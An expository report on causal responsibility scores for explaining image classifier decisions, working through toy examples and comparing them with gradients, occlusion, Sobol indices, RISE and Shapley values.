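# Causal responsibility as a measure for explaining model decisions, and how it differs from sensitivity analysis

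## What it means for part of an input to cause a decision

Causal responsibility is a score between 0 and 1 for how much one part of an input contributed to a model's decision about that input. A part can be a pixel, a block of pixels, or one feature in a row of a table. The score is based on the theory of actual causality, developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which defines whether one particular event caused another. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) extended the theory to measure the degree of responsibility. Researchers now use the score mainly to rank pixels by how much they contributed to the decisions of image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "bus" to a picture.

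Usually, a classifier has labelled an image, and someone wants to rank the image's parts by how much they contributed to that label. That person often cannot look inside the model. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks tend to be proprietary, particularly in healthcare, so users can only try inputs and read outputs. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) observes that responsibility requires only these inputs and outputs, and that the resulting explanation is local, meaning it covers one input and does not describe how the classifier behaves in general.

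Sensitivity analysis can also produce a ranking. It measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, either near one input or over a whole range. For a picture, sensitivity analysis near one input often uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's score for "bus" rises or falls as one pixel gets slightly brighter.

A feature can be a good predictor of a model's output without having caused it in a given case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, an applicant denied because of her gender, not her credit. SHAP, a popular family of tools that estimate each feature's contribution to an output, tends to split responsibility about evenly between the two. According to the paper, SHAP relies on correlation and misses which causal route was active for Alice, whereas an analysis of actual causality starts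 from that route.

### Variables, equations and interventions

To say that something would have gone differently, we need a description of what depends on what. A causal model describes this with variables and equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire. The model has one variable for whether lightning struck, one for whether an arsonist dropped a match, and one for whether the forest burned, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either source is enough to start a fire, the equation sets the fire variable to the maximum of the other two. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation uses the minimum instead. Background conditions outside the model, such as humidity and the arsonist's state of mind, determine the values of the lightning and match variables.

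The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of lightning and match determine the value of fire, but changing the value of fire does not change either of them. For example, if a volcano starts a fire, that does not cause anyone to light a match.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, discards the equation that would otherwise have determined it, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the forest example where either the match or lightning is enough to start a fire, if the match is set to 0, the forest burns if and only if lightning struck. What would have happened under different conditions can therefore be calculated, at least within the model.

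Halpern acknowledges that two closely related models can disagree on whether one event caused another, and that his definition does not determine which model is better. He considers this an advantage because it shifts the debate to how well each model describes the world. There is less to debate with classifiers than with forest fires, because the classifier is itself the equation and anyone with access can run it. But it remains open how to divide the input into parts and what to replace a removed part with.

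### A classifier as a two-layer model

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat a classifier as a causal model with two layers, the pixels on the first and the output on the second. Chockler and colleagues use a binary variable for each pixel, and the same construction works for blocks of pixels. The variable is 1 if the part is visible with its original values and 0 if it is masked, meaning replaced by a fixed substitute such as black. The output variable is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked picture the same label as the original and 0 otherwise. A single equation links the input variables to the output and represents all the weights and layers of the network.

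One can intervene on this model in practice by setting some switches to 0, making the corresponding copy of the picture (a mutant), and running the classifier on it to get a label. A picture cut into n parts has 2ⁿ such copies, including the unchanged one.

The causal model records only whether a mutant's label changed, so a change from "bus" to "minibus" counts the same as a change from "bus" to "toaster". A loss of confidence that doesn't change the label doesn't count. The model also assumes that masking one part of the input leaves the others unchanged, which is true of the pixels in an image file but may not be true of the columns in a table.

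### Two parts that each suffice

The obvious test for whether part of an input caused the label is to mask that part and see whether the label changes. Philosophers call this the but-for test, and a part is critical if masking it changes the label. The test gives the right answer when the label depends on a single part.

Testing whether a decision changes when one part of the input is changed fails to identify causes when the input contains more than enough to produce the decision. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) give the example "True or True", which stays true if either input alone is changed. They criticise an earlier definition by Tritscher and colleagues, which counts an input as relevant only if it is decisive, meaning that changing it alone would change the result. Under that definition,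 both inputs of "False or False" are relevant, but neither input of "True or True" is. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both inputs of "True or True" matter too, which seems right.

Photographs usually contain more than enough evidence for their label. In the 2024 paper, Chockler and Halpern describe a picture of a cat in which any of three sets of parts is enough for the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Covering the ears doesn't change the label, because the tail and hind paws are still visible. Under the but-for test, none of these parts is a cause of the label, which is a poor result because the picture clearly shows a cat.

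The same failure occurs in hardware verification. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a specification that requires a grant for every request, and a design that answers one request with three grants in a row. The specification still holds if any one grant is removed. The standard check tests each grant separately, so it marks all three as not covered by the specification.

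Halpern and Pearl repair the test by letting it start from a changed situation. A part of the input is an actual cause if it becomes critical after some other parts are changed in a way that preserves the decision. Those other parts form its witness set, which is sometimes called a contingency set. In "True or True", switching the second input to False leaves the formula true but makes it depend entirely on the first input, so the first input is a cause. By the same argument, the second input is also a cause.

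Without the proviso, one could mask the entire cat, then mask a patch of the sofa behind it, observe that the label "cat" has gone, and conclude that the patch of sofa caused the label. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues require that changing the witness set, or any subset of it, leave the decision unchanged.

Halpern later revised the definition so that one can hold some of the other variables at their actual values but cannot change them arbitrarily. Under the revision, the cause of "True or True" is the pair of inputs together, and each input is part of a cause. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues report that when inputs are on/off and do not influence one another, the single inputs identified by the test with a witness set are exactly those that are part of a cause under the revision. They also follow Halpern's convention of calling a part of a cause a cause. The two-layer model of a classifier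 meets both conditions, so one can work with the more intuitive version.

A causal model with only two layers can count too many things as causes, as a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it; Billy's would have done so a moment later. A model with just the two throws and the bottle makes both throws causes, since each becomes critical once the other is gone. Most people would say that only Suzy broke the bottle. Chockler and Halpern get that verdict in their 2004 paper by adding variables for whose rock hit. A two-layer model of a classifier cannot include such variables, so if one cue suppresses another inside the network, much as Suzy's rock pre-empts Billy's, both cues will still count as causes. Anyone who treats the network as a closed box has to accept this limitation.

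### Responsibility in an election

Something can be a cause to a greater or lesser degree. Chockler and Halpern introduce this degree of responsibility with the example of an election in which eleven people vote and Mr. B beats Mr. G by simple majority.

Suppose first that Mr. B beats Mr. G 6–5. Each of Mr. B's six voters is critical, because he would have lost if any one of them had switched. No other vote has to change first, so each of the six has responsibility 1. The five who voted for Mr. G are not causes of Mr. B's victory and have responsibility 0.

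Suppose that the vote is 11–0. Switching any single vote would not change the outcome, so by the but-for test nobody caused the victory. But if five voters switch, Mr. B still wins 6–5, and each of his remaining voters is critical. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by one more than the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter critical. Here that number is five, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 1001–0, it falls to 1/501. If we only classified voters as causes or not, we could not distinguish a voter in the landslide from one in the close race.

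The revised definition also gives 1/6, but the calculation is different. At least six voters would have had to switch together for Mr. B to lose, so each voter in such a group of six has a responsibility of 1/6.

A voter's score measures how close the actual situation is to one in which that voter alone decides the outcome. The scores need not sum to 1; they total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. Chockler cites evidence that the score qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports the order in which the measure ranks causes more than it supports exact values, such as 1/6 rather than 1/5.

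Responsibility assumes that the facts and rules are known. Blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is the expected degree of responsibility of an action, given what the agent knew beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Neither notion amounts to moral responsibility, because both leave out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, which a pixel does not have.

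### A picture with four parts

A toy example shows the difficulty. A picture has four parts, A, B, C and D, all visible. The model labels it "bus" if C is visible, or if A and B are both visible. D has no effect on the label.

Real classifiers behave in roughly this way. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels "bus" although a person blocks the middle of the view. With everything else masked, the rear tyre is enough to get the label. The front tyre is enough only when combined with a very small piece of the rear one. In the toy picture, C corresponds to the rear tyre, while A and B correspond to two pieces that are enough only together.

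Each of the four parts can be visible or masked, which gives sixteen versions of the picture. The label stays the same in ten of them: the eight in which C is visible, and the two in which C is masked but A and B are both visible. It changes in the other six.

Masking any one part of the full picture leaves the label unchanged. Without C, the model still has A and B, and without either A or B, it still has C. D has no effect on the label. All four parts therefore fail the but-for test, so the test treats C, which is enough to produce the label by itself, the same as D.

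We can distinguish these parts by masking others first. If we mask A, the label stays because C is visible, but masking C then removes it, so C is an actual cause. If we mask C first, the label stays because A and B are both visible. Masking either one then removes it, so A and B are actual causes too. Masking D never changes the label, whichever other parts we mask first.

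## Computing the degree of responsibility exactly

In the four-part picture, A, B and C are causes of the label "bus" and D is not. To score each part, we need exact conditions for being a cause and a way to find the smallest witness set.

### The conditions and the score

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues state the conditions for a single part X of the input. X is a cause of the decision if there is a set W of parts, possibly empty, such that:

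1. X is not in W.
2. Changing W, or any subset of W, leaves the decision as it was.
3. Changing W and X together changes the decision.
4. No smaller set inside W would do the same job.

W is then a witness set for X. If the smallest witness set for X has k parts, the degree of responsibility of X is 1/(k+1), as in the election. A part with no witness set has responsibility 0. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) applies essentially the same conditions to pixels, where changing a pixel means painting it a background colour.

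Without the phrase "or any subset", condition 2 would let some events count as causes when they are not. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. The formula is the same as in the toy picture, C or (A and B). Suppose that A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Nobody would say that A's loading the gun caused the death. But let W be B and C, and change both, so that B shoots and C does not. The prisoner still dies, and A's loading is now critical. If we checked only the whole of W, A would count as a cause with responsibility 1/3. Checking the subsets as well rules A out, because the prisoner survives when only C's action changes.

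Older definitions, such as the one for logic circuits in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, 2003), check only the whole of W, not its subsets. This makes no difference for the toy picture, because revealing a part never loses the label. If the label stays the same when all of W is masked, it also stays the same when only some of W is masked. But with a real classifier, masking one patch may lose the label and masking a second may bring it back.

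### Searching for the smallest witness set

The exact computation follows directly from the definition. The first step is to mask the part alone and run the model. If the label changes, the score is 1. Otherwise, the search tries every witness set of one other part, then every set of two, and so on, stopping at the first set that makes the part critical. Searching from small sets to large ones automatically satisfies condition 4. Checking condition 2 requires no extra model runs, since the search has already run the model on every smaller subset of W.

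Masking any one part of the four-part picture doesn't change the label, so no part has a degree of responsibility of 1. We next consider witness sets of one part.

Masking one other part first is enough to make any of three parts, A, B or C, critical. Masking A makes C critical, and masking C makes both A and B critical, so each of the three scores 1/2. Masking B first does not make A critical, however, because C still produces the label.

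For D, the search has to check all eight subsets of A, B and C, including the empty one. Five of them leave the label in place, and masking D afterwards does not change it. The other three (A and C, B and C, and all three parts) remove the label by themselves, so they fail condition 2, and D scores 0. A score of 0 takes the most computation to establish, because the search can stop only after checking every set.

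A small witness set is easy to miss when working by hand. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman describe a circuit whose output is 1 if at least two of X, Y and Z are 1, or if X and U are both 1. When all four variables are 1, they give X a responsibility of 1/3, reasoning that two other variables have to change before X becomes critical. This looks like a mistake, because changing Y alone is enough. With Y at 0, the output is still 1 because X and Z are both 1. If X also changes to 0, only Z and U are still 1, so the output becomes 0. Since only one other variable has to change, X has a responsibility of 1/2 under their own definition.

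A, B and C tie in the picture, although C has two witness sets of size 1, since either A or B will do, while A and B each have only one. They tie because the score depends only on the size of the smallest witness set. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a paper on dividing responsibility among several agents, lists the number of such witness sets among the things that the score ignores.

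### Causes as sets

Halpern's 2015 definition, under which a cause can be a set of parts, gives the same scores. It allows some inputs to be held at their actual values, but this changes nothing in a two-layer model because the inputs do not influence one another. A set of parts is therefore a cause if masking all of it removes the label and masking any smaller set within it does not.

To remove "bus" from the four-part picture, we must mask C and either A or B, so the minimal sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. The matching score, which Chockler and colleagues take from Halpern's later book, is 1 divided by the sum of the set's size and the number of variables held fixed. Here we hold nothing fixed, so A, B and C score 1/2 each, and D scores 0 because it belongs to neither set.

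The two calculations agree for every model of this kind because adding a part to its smallest witness set gives the smallest of Halpern's sets that contains the part, and that set has size k+1.

Halpern sees reasons both for saying that A and C together caused the label and for saying that each of them did. Allowing sets as causes distinguishes a forest fire that needed both lightning and a match, where each is a cause, from a fire that needed only one of them, where the pair is the cause. But he grants that people usually call each of the two a cause in either case.

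The agreement also depends on each part having only two possible values. Halpern repeats an example from Livengood in which a candidate wins a vote 17–2. Under the older definitions, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but those two votes become causes if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and either losing voter could then have forced a tie by switching too. Under the 2015 definition, the two votes are not causes in either election. The problem does not arise when the parts are pixels that are either visible or masked, but it does when they are columns of numbers in a table.

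### Starting from a blank picture

In their 2026 paper, Chockler and colleagues instead start with the whole picture masked and look for parts that restore the original label when unmasked. A sufficient explanation is a set of parts that produces the original label when everything else is masked, and that contains no smaller set that does the same. A part's degree of sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it. If no sufficient explanation contains the part, the degree is 0.

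In the four-part picture, revealing C alone produces "bus", so {C} is a sufficient explanation and C scores 1. A and B produce the label together but not separately, so {A, B} is also a sufficient explanation and each scores 1/2. A set such as {A, C} does not qualify, because C is enough without A. D scores 0 because any set that produces the label with D also produces it without D, so no sufficient explanation contains D.

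The score works only if the fully masked picture gets a different label from the original. Chockler and colleagues point out that if the model labels a black square "bus", the only sufficient explanation is the empty set. Every part of every bus picture then scores 0. A classifier has to give a black square some label, so masking with black always makes the score useless for one label.

Sufficient responsibility is ordinary responsibility applied to the blank picture instead of the original. Chockler and colleagues prove that, when the blank picture is not labelled "bus", the sufficient explanations are exactly the causes, in Halpern's 2015 sense, of its not having that label. The absence of C is one such cause, because revealing C would be enough to change the label to "bus". The joint absence of A and B is another.

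### Why the two scores disagree about C

| Part | Smallest witness set | Responsibility | Smallest sufficient explanation | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {C} | 1/2 | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| B | {C} | 1/2 | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| C | {A} or {B} | 1/2 | {C} | 1 |
| D | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Ordinary responsibility depends on what must be masked to change the decision. In the unmasked image, masking C changes the decision only if A or B is also masked, and masking A changes it only if C is also masked. Sufficient responsibility depends on what is enough to produce the decision. C produces the label on its own, while A does so only together with B.

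Responsibility and sufficient responsibility differ most in two extreme cases. If a label requires all of ten parts, each part is critical and has a responsibility of 1. The only sufficient explanation contains all ten parts, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/10. If any one of the ten parts is enough for the label, each has a responsibility of 1/10 and a sufficient responsibility of 1.

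Ordinary responsibility is the right measure of whether a decision would survive damage or tampering. Chockler and Halpern proposed it in 2004 as a measure of fault tolerance: if no component of a system has a responsibility above 1/3, the system can survive any two simultaneous failures. The highest responsibility in the toy picture is 1/2, so by the same reasoning the label survives the loss of any one part. C's sufficient responsibility of 1 does not mean that the label requires C, since covering C alone leaves the label unchanged.

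Sufficient responsibility is better for showing someone what the model could have based its decision on. Anyone can check that C alone is enough for the label "bus" by running the model once on a picture with only C visible. The score is also a better guide for building such a picture, which we can do by revealing parts in order of their score until the label appears. Sufficient responsibility ranks C first, so we reveal only C. Ordinary responsibility leaves A, B and C tied, so we might reveal A before C and include a part we don't need.

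Its weakness is that it relies on the model's output for images that are almost entirely black, which are unlike anything in an ordinary set of training photographs. Ordinary responsibility has the same weakness when the smallest witness sets are large.

In 2021, Chockler, Kroening and Sun defined their ranking by the 1/(k+1) score, while the 2026 paper, which shares those three authors, defines it by sufficient responsibility. Both papers often call their score just "responsibility", so readers comparing published numbers should check which score was used.

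### A fast method when each variable occurs once

If we know the rule behind the decision and it mentions each variable only once, we don't need to search through witness sets. Such a rule is called a read-once formula, and we can draw it as a tree. For "C or (A and B)", the root is an "or" gate that branches to C and to an "and" gate, which branches to A and B. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute the responsibility of every variable in two passes over the tree, one upwards and one downwards.

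The upward pass gives each node a count, the smallest number of variables that must change to change the node's value. A, B and C each have a count of 1. The "and" gate is true and turns false as soon as either A or B does, so it takes the smaller of its branches' counts, which is 1. The "or" gate stays true until both of its branches are false, so we add their counts and get 2. The root's count is the smallest number of parts whose masking removes the label, and 2 matches the size of {A, C}.

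The downward pass counts how many other variables must change first, starting from 0 at the root. Since both branches of the "or" gate are true, changing one affects the output only after its sibling has turned false. Each branch therefore receives the root's count plus the minimum number of changes that would make its sibling false, which is 0 + 1 = 1 for both C and the "and" gate. Either variable below the "and" gate can make it false alone, so A and B also receive a count of 1. Each variable's score is 1 divided by one more than its count, so A, B and C each score 1/2. D does not occur in the formula and scores 0.

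When only one branch accounts for a gate's value, the downward pass follows only that branch. In Halpern's prisoner example, the "or" gate has one true branch, C's shot, and one false branch, because B did not shoot. The pass goes only to C, who gets a responsibility of 1. A and B get 0, as Halpern wanted.

Under the published rule, we add the numbers of changes needed to flip the two branches if flipping both flips the gate. Taken literally, that includes an "and" gate with two true branches, where adding would be wrong. The method works if implementers apply the rule only to gates that neither branch can flip alone.

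Each pass visits every node once, so the running time is linear in the length of the formula. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman had already found a linear-time method in 2003, but theirs handles one variable at a time.

Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman show that renaming repeated variables does not extend this to all formulas, because it changes the scores. If p, q and r are all true, then p is critical for "(p and q) or (p and r)" and has a responsibility of 1. If we give the two occurrences of p different names, one other variable must change before either is critical, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. They argue that the renamed formula can be the better model if each occurrence stands for a process that can fail independently. That does not apply to a pixel, because masking it removes it from every computation in the network.

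The fast method is therefore of little use for explaining a neural network directly. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use it to produce correct answers for testing explanation tools. For formulas with repeated variables, they work through the whole truth table instead.

### How hard the general problem is

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A yes/no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

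A set of parts is a sufficient explanation if it produces the label and no smaller set inside it does. One run of the model checks the first condition. The second is harder to confirm, because we seem to have to rule out every smaller subset. If the condition fails, one smaller subset that produces the label is enough to prove it. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete.

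Their proof shows that a fast checker would also solve a famous hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false under every assignment of values. They treat the variables of any such formula as the parts of a picture and build a model that outputs "bus" when either the formula is true or all the parts are visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, the model outputs "bus" only for the full picture, so the set of all parts is a sufficient explanation. If some assignment makes the formula true, the set of all parts is not a sufficient explanation, either because a smaller set also produces "bus" or because the full picture doesn't. Checking that one set therefore determines whether the formula can be true.

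The model in this proof is unusual because revealing more parts can make it stop giving the label. If a model never did this, we could check a set efficiently by leaving out one part at a time, but finding the smallest sufficient explanation would still be hard.

Computing the degree of sufficient responsibility means finding a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and colleagues show that this problem is complete for the class FP^NP[log n], which contains the problems a computer could solve quickly with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any NP question. The number of questions may grow only with the logarithm of the input's size. Here, the first question would be whether there is an explanation with at most half of the parts. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about ten questions are enough for a thousand parts. However, no such device exists,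 and each question is itself a hard problem.

The published proof is only an outline and does not explain how the oracle would confirm that the explanation containing a particular part has no smaller sufficient set within it. This check could only make the problem harder, so the practical conclusion still holds.

The argument goes back to the 2004 paper by Chockler and Halpern, who analysed ordinary responsibility in causal models of any depth. A witness set in these models must preserve the outcome however we reset the variables between cause and effect. Computing responsibility therefore requires a more powerful oracle, one that can answer questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?" Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman proved that if all variables are binary, an NP oracle is enough and the problem is again FP^NP[log n]-complete.

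Small changes to the definition of a cause affect these results. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) found that when Halpern and Pearl tightened their original definition to deal with cases like the prisoner's, they changed the difficulty of computing both causes and responsibility. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues had to introduce a new family of complexity classes to describe the new difficulty. Halpern counts lower complexity among the advantages of his 2015 version, but the general problem is not easy under any of the versions.

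### Why brute force fails on images

The direct method is to run the model on every mutant and compute the scores from the results. An input with four parts needs 16 runs. Twenty parts need about a million runs, which take about 17 minutes at a thousand runs per second. Forty parts would take about 35 years at the same speed. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and the number of its mutants has 15,105 digits.

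We also cannot safely skip any mutants if we see only the model's inputs and outputs, because a part that has made no difference so far might be critical in the one mutant we have not tried.

Limiting the size of the witness sets makes responsibility easier to compute in some fields. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman note that deciding whether a part's responsibility is at least 1/k takes about n^k steps for n parts, which is feasible when k is 2 or 3. This is often enough in hardware verification, where engineers need to know whether a component has one backup or two. Chockler also recommends a threshold on the score, so that the computation finds only the most influential causes and remains manageable for real systems.

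A threshold of this kind does not make the exact calculation practical for pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and trying them all would probably yield nothing, since blacking out three pixels rarely changes a classifier's decision. The smallest witness set for a single pixel is likely to contain hundreds or thousands of others. Sufficient explanations are also large. Those that Chockler and colleagues find with their approximate method cover 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average, or roughly 1,500 to 2,500 pixels here. An exact search would have to check all the smaller sets first. Tools for images therefore compute exact scores only for a handful of large blocks at a time, and approximate the scores of the pixels inside them.

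## How responsibility differs from sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when an input changes. Responsibility measures how few other changes are needed before altering one part of the input would alter the label. A part can score high on one measure and zero on the other, even when both are computed from the same mutated inputs.

In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) contrast the two approaches in a study of simulated cars that a neural network steers past obstacles. To apply sensitivity analysis to a crash, engineers shift the obstacles in the scene and record what happens. Yaacov and colleagues write that this can identify the parts of the scene associated with the failure but does not generate an explanation, by which they mean a sufficient explanation made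 up of obstacles.

Responsibility and sensitivity analysis differ in what they compute from the model's outputs. An exact computation of responsibility masks parts of a picture and runs the model on the masked copies. Many sensitivity methods do the same, though some use calculus.

### Changing one part of the full picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by the gradient. They begin with a model whose score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, where I lists the pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, with the weights

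w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its weight or, in a colour image, the largest such value among the colour channels. The method is very fast because a single backward pass through the network produces all the weights. However, it requires access to the model's internals.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large derivative as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Here "least" refers to how far one pixel's value moves while all the others stay fixed. Responsibility is also based on small changes, but it depends on how many other parts change, not on how far they move.

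Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, needs no access to the inside of the model. It masks one region at a time and records the effect on the output:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i masked).

Here f can be the model's score for "bus", or it can be 1 if the label is "bus" and 0 if it is not. In the second case, occlusion is the but-for test from the start of the report, and all four parts of the toy picture score 0. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) describe the same failure for faces in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Covering an eye and the mouth together may lower the model's score a lot, even though covering either one alone may barely lower it.

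The gradient does no better on the toy picture. A label that is either 0 or 1 has no useful slope, so we need a smooth version of the rule "C, or A and B". Let a, b and c run from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully visible), and let the score be c + ab − abc, which equals the label whenever each part is fully visible or fully masked. The slope is 1 − ab for C and b(1 − c) for A. In the full picture, where a, b and c are all 1, both slopes are 0, and so are those for B and D. Other smooth versions would have different slopes, because the sixteen labels don't determine the score when parts are partly masked. But Fel and colleagues note that gradients in real networks also often vanish when the score is near its maximum.

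Integrated gradients, a partial remedy, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank picture, to the real picture. When every part has visibility t, the slope for C is 1 − t², which averages 2/3 as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope for A and B is t − t², which averages 1/6. D stays at 0. A, B and C no longer score 0 despite their redundancy, because along most of the path A and B do not yet make C superfluous.

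### Averaging over many mutants

Variance-based sensitivity analysis masks many parts at once. Scientists first used it in fields such as physics and economics to find which inputs account for most of the variation in a complicated model's output. Fel and colleagues adapted it to images. The method treats the state of each part as a random variable Xᵢ, which makes the model's output f random too. It then divides the variance of f among the parts and their combinations.

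The results are called Sobol indices. The first-order index of part i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f),

where E[f | Xᵢ] is the average output given the state of part i. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f),

where X₋ᵢ stands for the states of all the parts except i. The first-order index is the share of the variance that part i accounts for by itself. The total index adds its share in every interaction with other parts, so it is never smaller than the first-order index.

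Suppose each part of the toy picture is visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Ten of the sixteen mutants keep the label, so the average output is 5/8 and the variance is 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64.

The label appears in all eight mutants with C visible and two of the eight with C masked. The averages, 1 and 1/4, are each 3/8 from the overall average of 5/8, so their variance is 9/64. Dividing by the label's total variance, 15/64, gives C a first-order index of 9/15, or 0.60. The label appears in six of the eight mutants with A visible and four of the eight with A masked. Those averages are each 1/8 from 5/8, which gives A an index of 1/15, or 0.067. B has the same index by symmetry. D's index is 0 because the label appears in five of eight mutants whether D is visible or masked.

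For the total index, we fix the other three parts and check whether the label still varies. It varies with C unless A and B are both visible, which leaves six of the eight settings. The variance is 1/4 in each of those six, so the average over all eight is 12/64 and C's total index is 0.80. The label varies with A only if B is visible and C is masked, in two of the eight settings, so A's total index is 0.267. B's is the same by symmetry, and D again scores 0. A's total index is four times its first-order index because most of A's effect depends on what else is visible.

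Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as an approximation to occlusion, since both measure one region at a time. The approximation can be poor. In the toy picture, C scores 0 by occlusion and 0.60 by the first-order index, because occlusion keeps everything else visible while the first-order index averages over every state of the other parts.

A method called RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, also masks random sets of regions. It averages the masks, weighting each by the score that the model gives the resulting mutant. For a single part, after dividing by how often the part is visible, this amounts to the average output over the mutants that show it:

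Rᵢ = E[f | Xᵢ = 1].

From the counts above, C scores 1, A and B score 3/4, and D scores 5/8. D has no effect on the label, so its score equals the share of all mutants that keep the label. The scores rank the parts correctly, but the score of a part with no effect differs from picture to picture.

Researchers still build on this kind of averaging. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan measures how sensitive a prediction is to each region by adding up thousands of random masks, each weighted by 1 − |P − P′|, where P is the model's confidence in the original image and P′ is its confidence in the mutant. If we use labels instead of confidences, the weight is 1 when the mutant keeps the label and 0 otherwise. In the toy example, C then scores 8, A and B score 6 each, and D scores 5. These are the RISE scores before division by 8.

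According to Tan, almost all explanation methods share the weaknesses we saw in responsibility, namely unnatural mutants and a dependence on the masking colour.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible, and n is the number of parts, then part i scores

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i added) − v(S)),

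where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weights make this the average contribution of part i over all the orders in which we could reveal the parts. In the toy picture, exactly one part brings in the label in any order. D never does, so only the order of A, B and C matters. A brings in the label only in the order B, A, C, which is one order in six. B also does so in one order, and C in the other four. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C, 1/6 for A and B, and 0 for D.

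These numbers are the same as those from integrated gradients because we can generate a random order by giving each part a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The slope for a part at visibility t is the chance that its arrival produces the label if it arrives at time t.

### The scores side by side

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, smooth version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion of the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
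| First-order Sobol index | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0 |
| RISE | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Sufficient responsibility and every method that averages over mutants rank C first. Ordinary responsibility gives the three causes the same score and D a different one.

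The agreement among the averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because both Sobol indices and RISE rank the parts here by the same number. That number is the share of settings of the other parts in which a given part is critical, which is 6/8 for C, 2/8 for A and B, and 0 for D. The total index is proportional to this share, the first-order index is proportional to its square, and the RISE score is 5/8 plus half the share. The same relations hold, with the overall average in place of 5/8, and the three rankings therefore match, for any model in which revealing a part never loses the label, provided that each part is visible half the time.

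The relative sizes of the scores vary between measures even more than their order does. C scores nine times as high as A on the first-order index, four times as high on the Shapley value, three times as high on the total index, and the same as A on responsibility. A statement such as "C matters three times as much as A" therefore means little unless it names the measure.

### Moving the threshold

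In the toy picture, the gradient misses causes that responsibility finds, but the reverse also happens. For example, a model might output the label 1 if 3x + y exceeds a threshold. We want to explain its output when x and y are both 1, and masking sets an input to 0. The score 3x + y does not include the threshold, so its gradient is 3 for x and 1 for y at any threshold.

| Threshold | What the label needs | Gradient of the score (x, y) | Shapley value of the label (x, y) | Responsibility (x, y) |
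|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x or y | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3.5 | x and y | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

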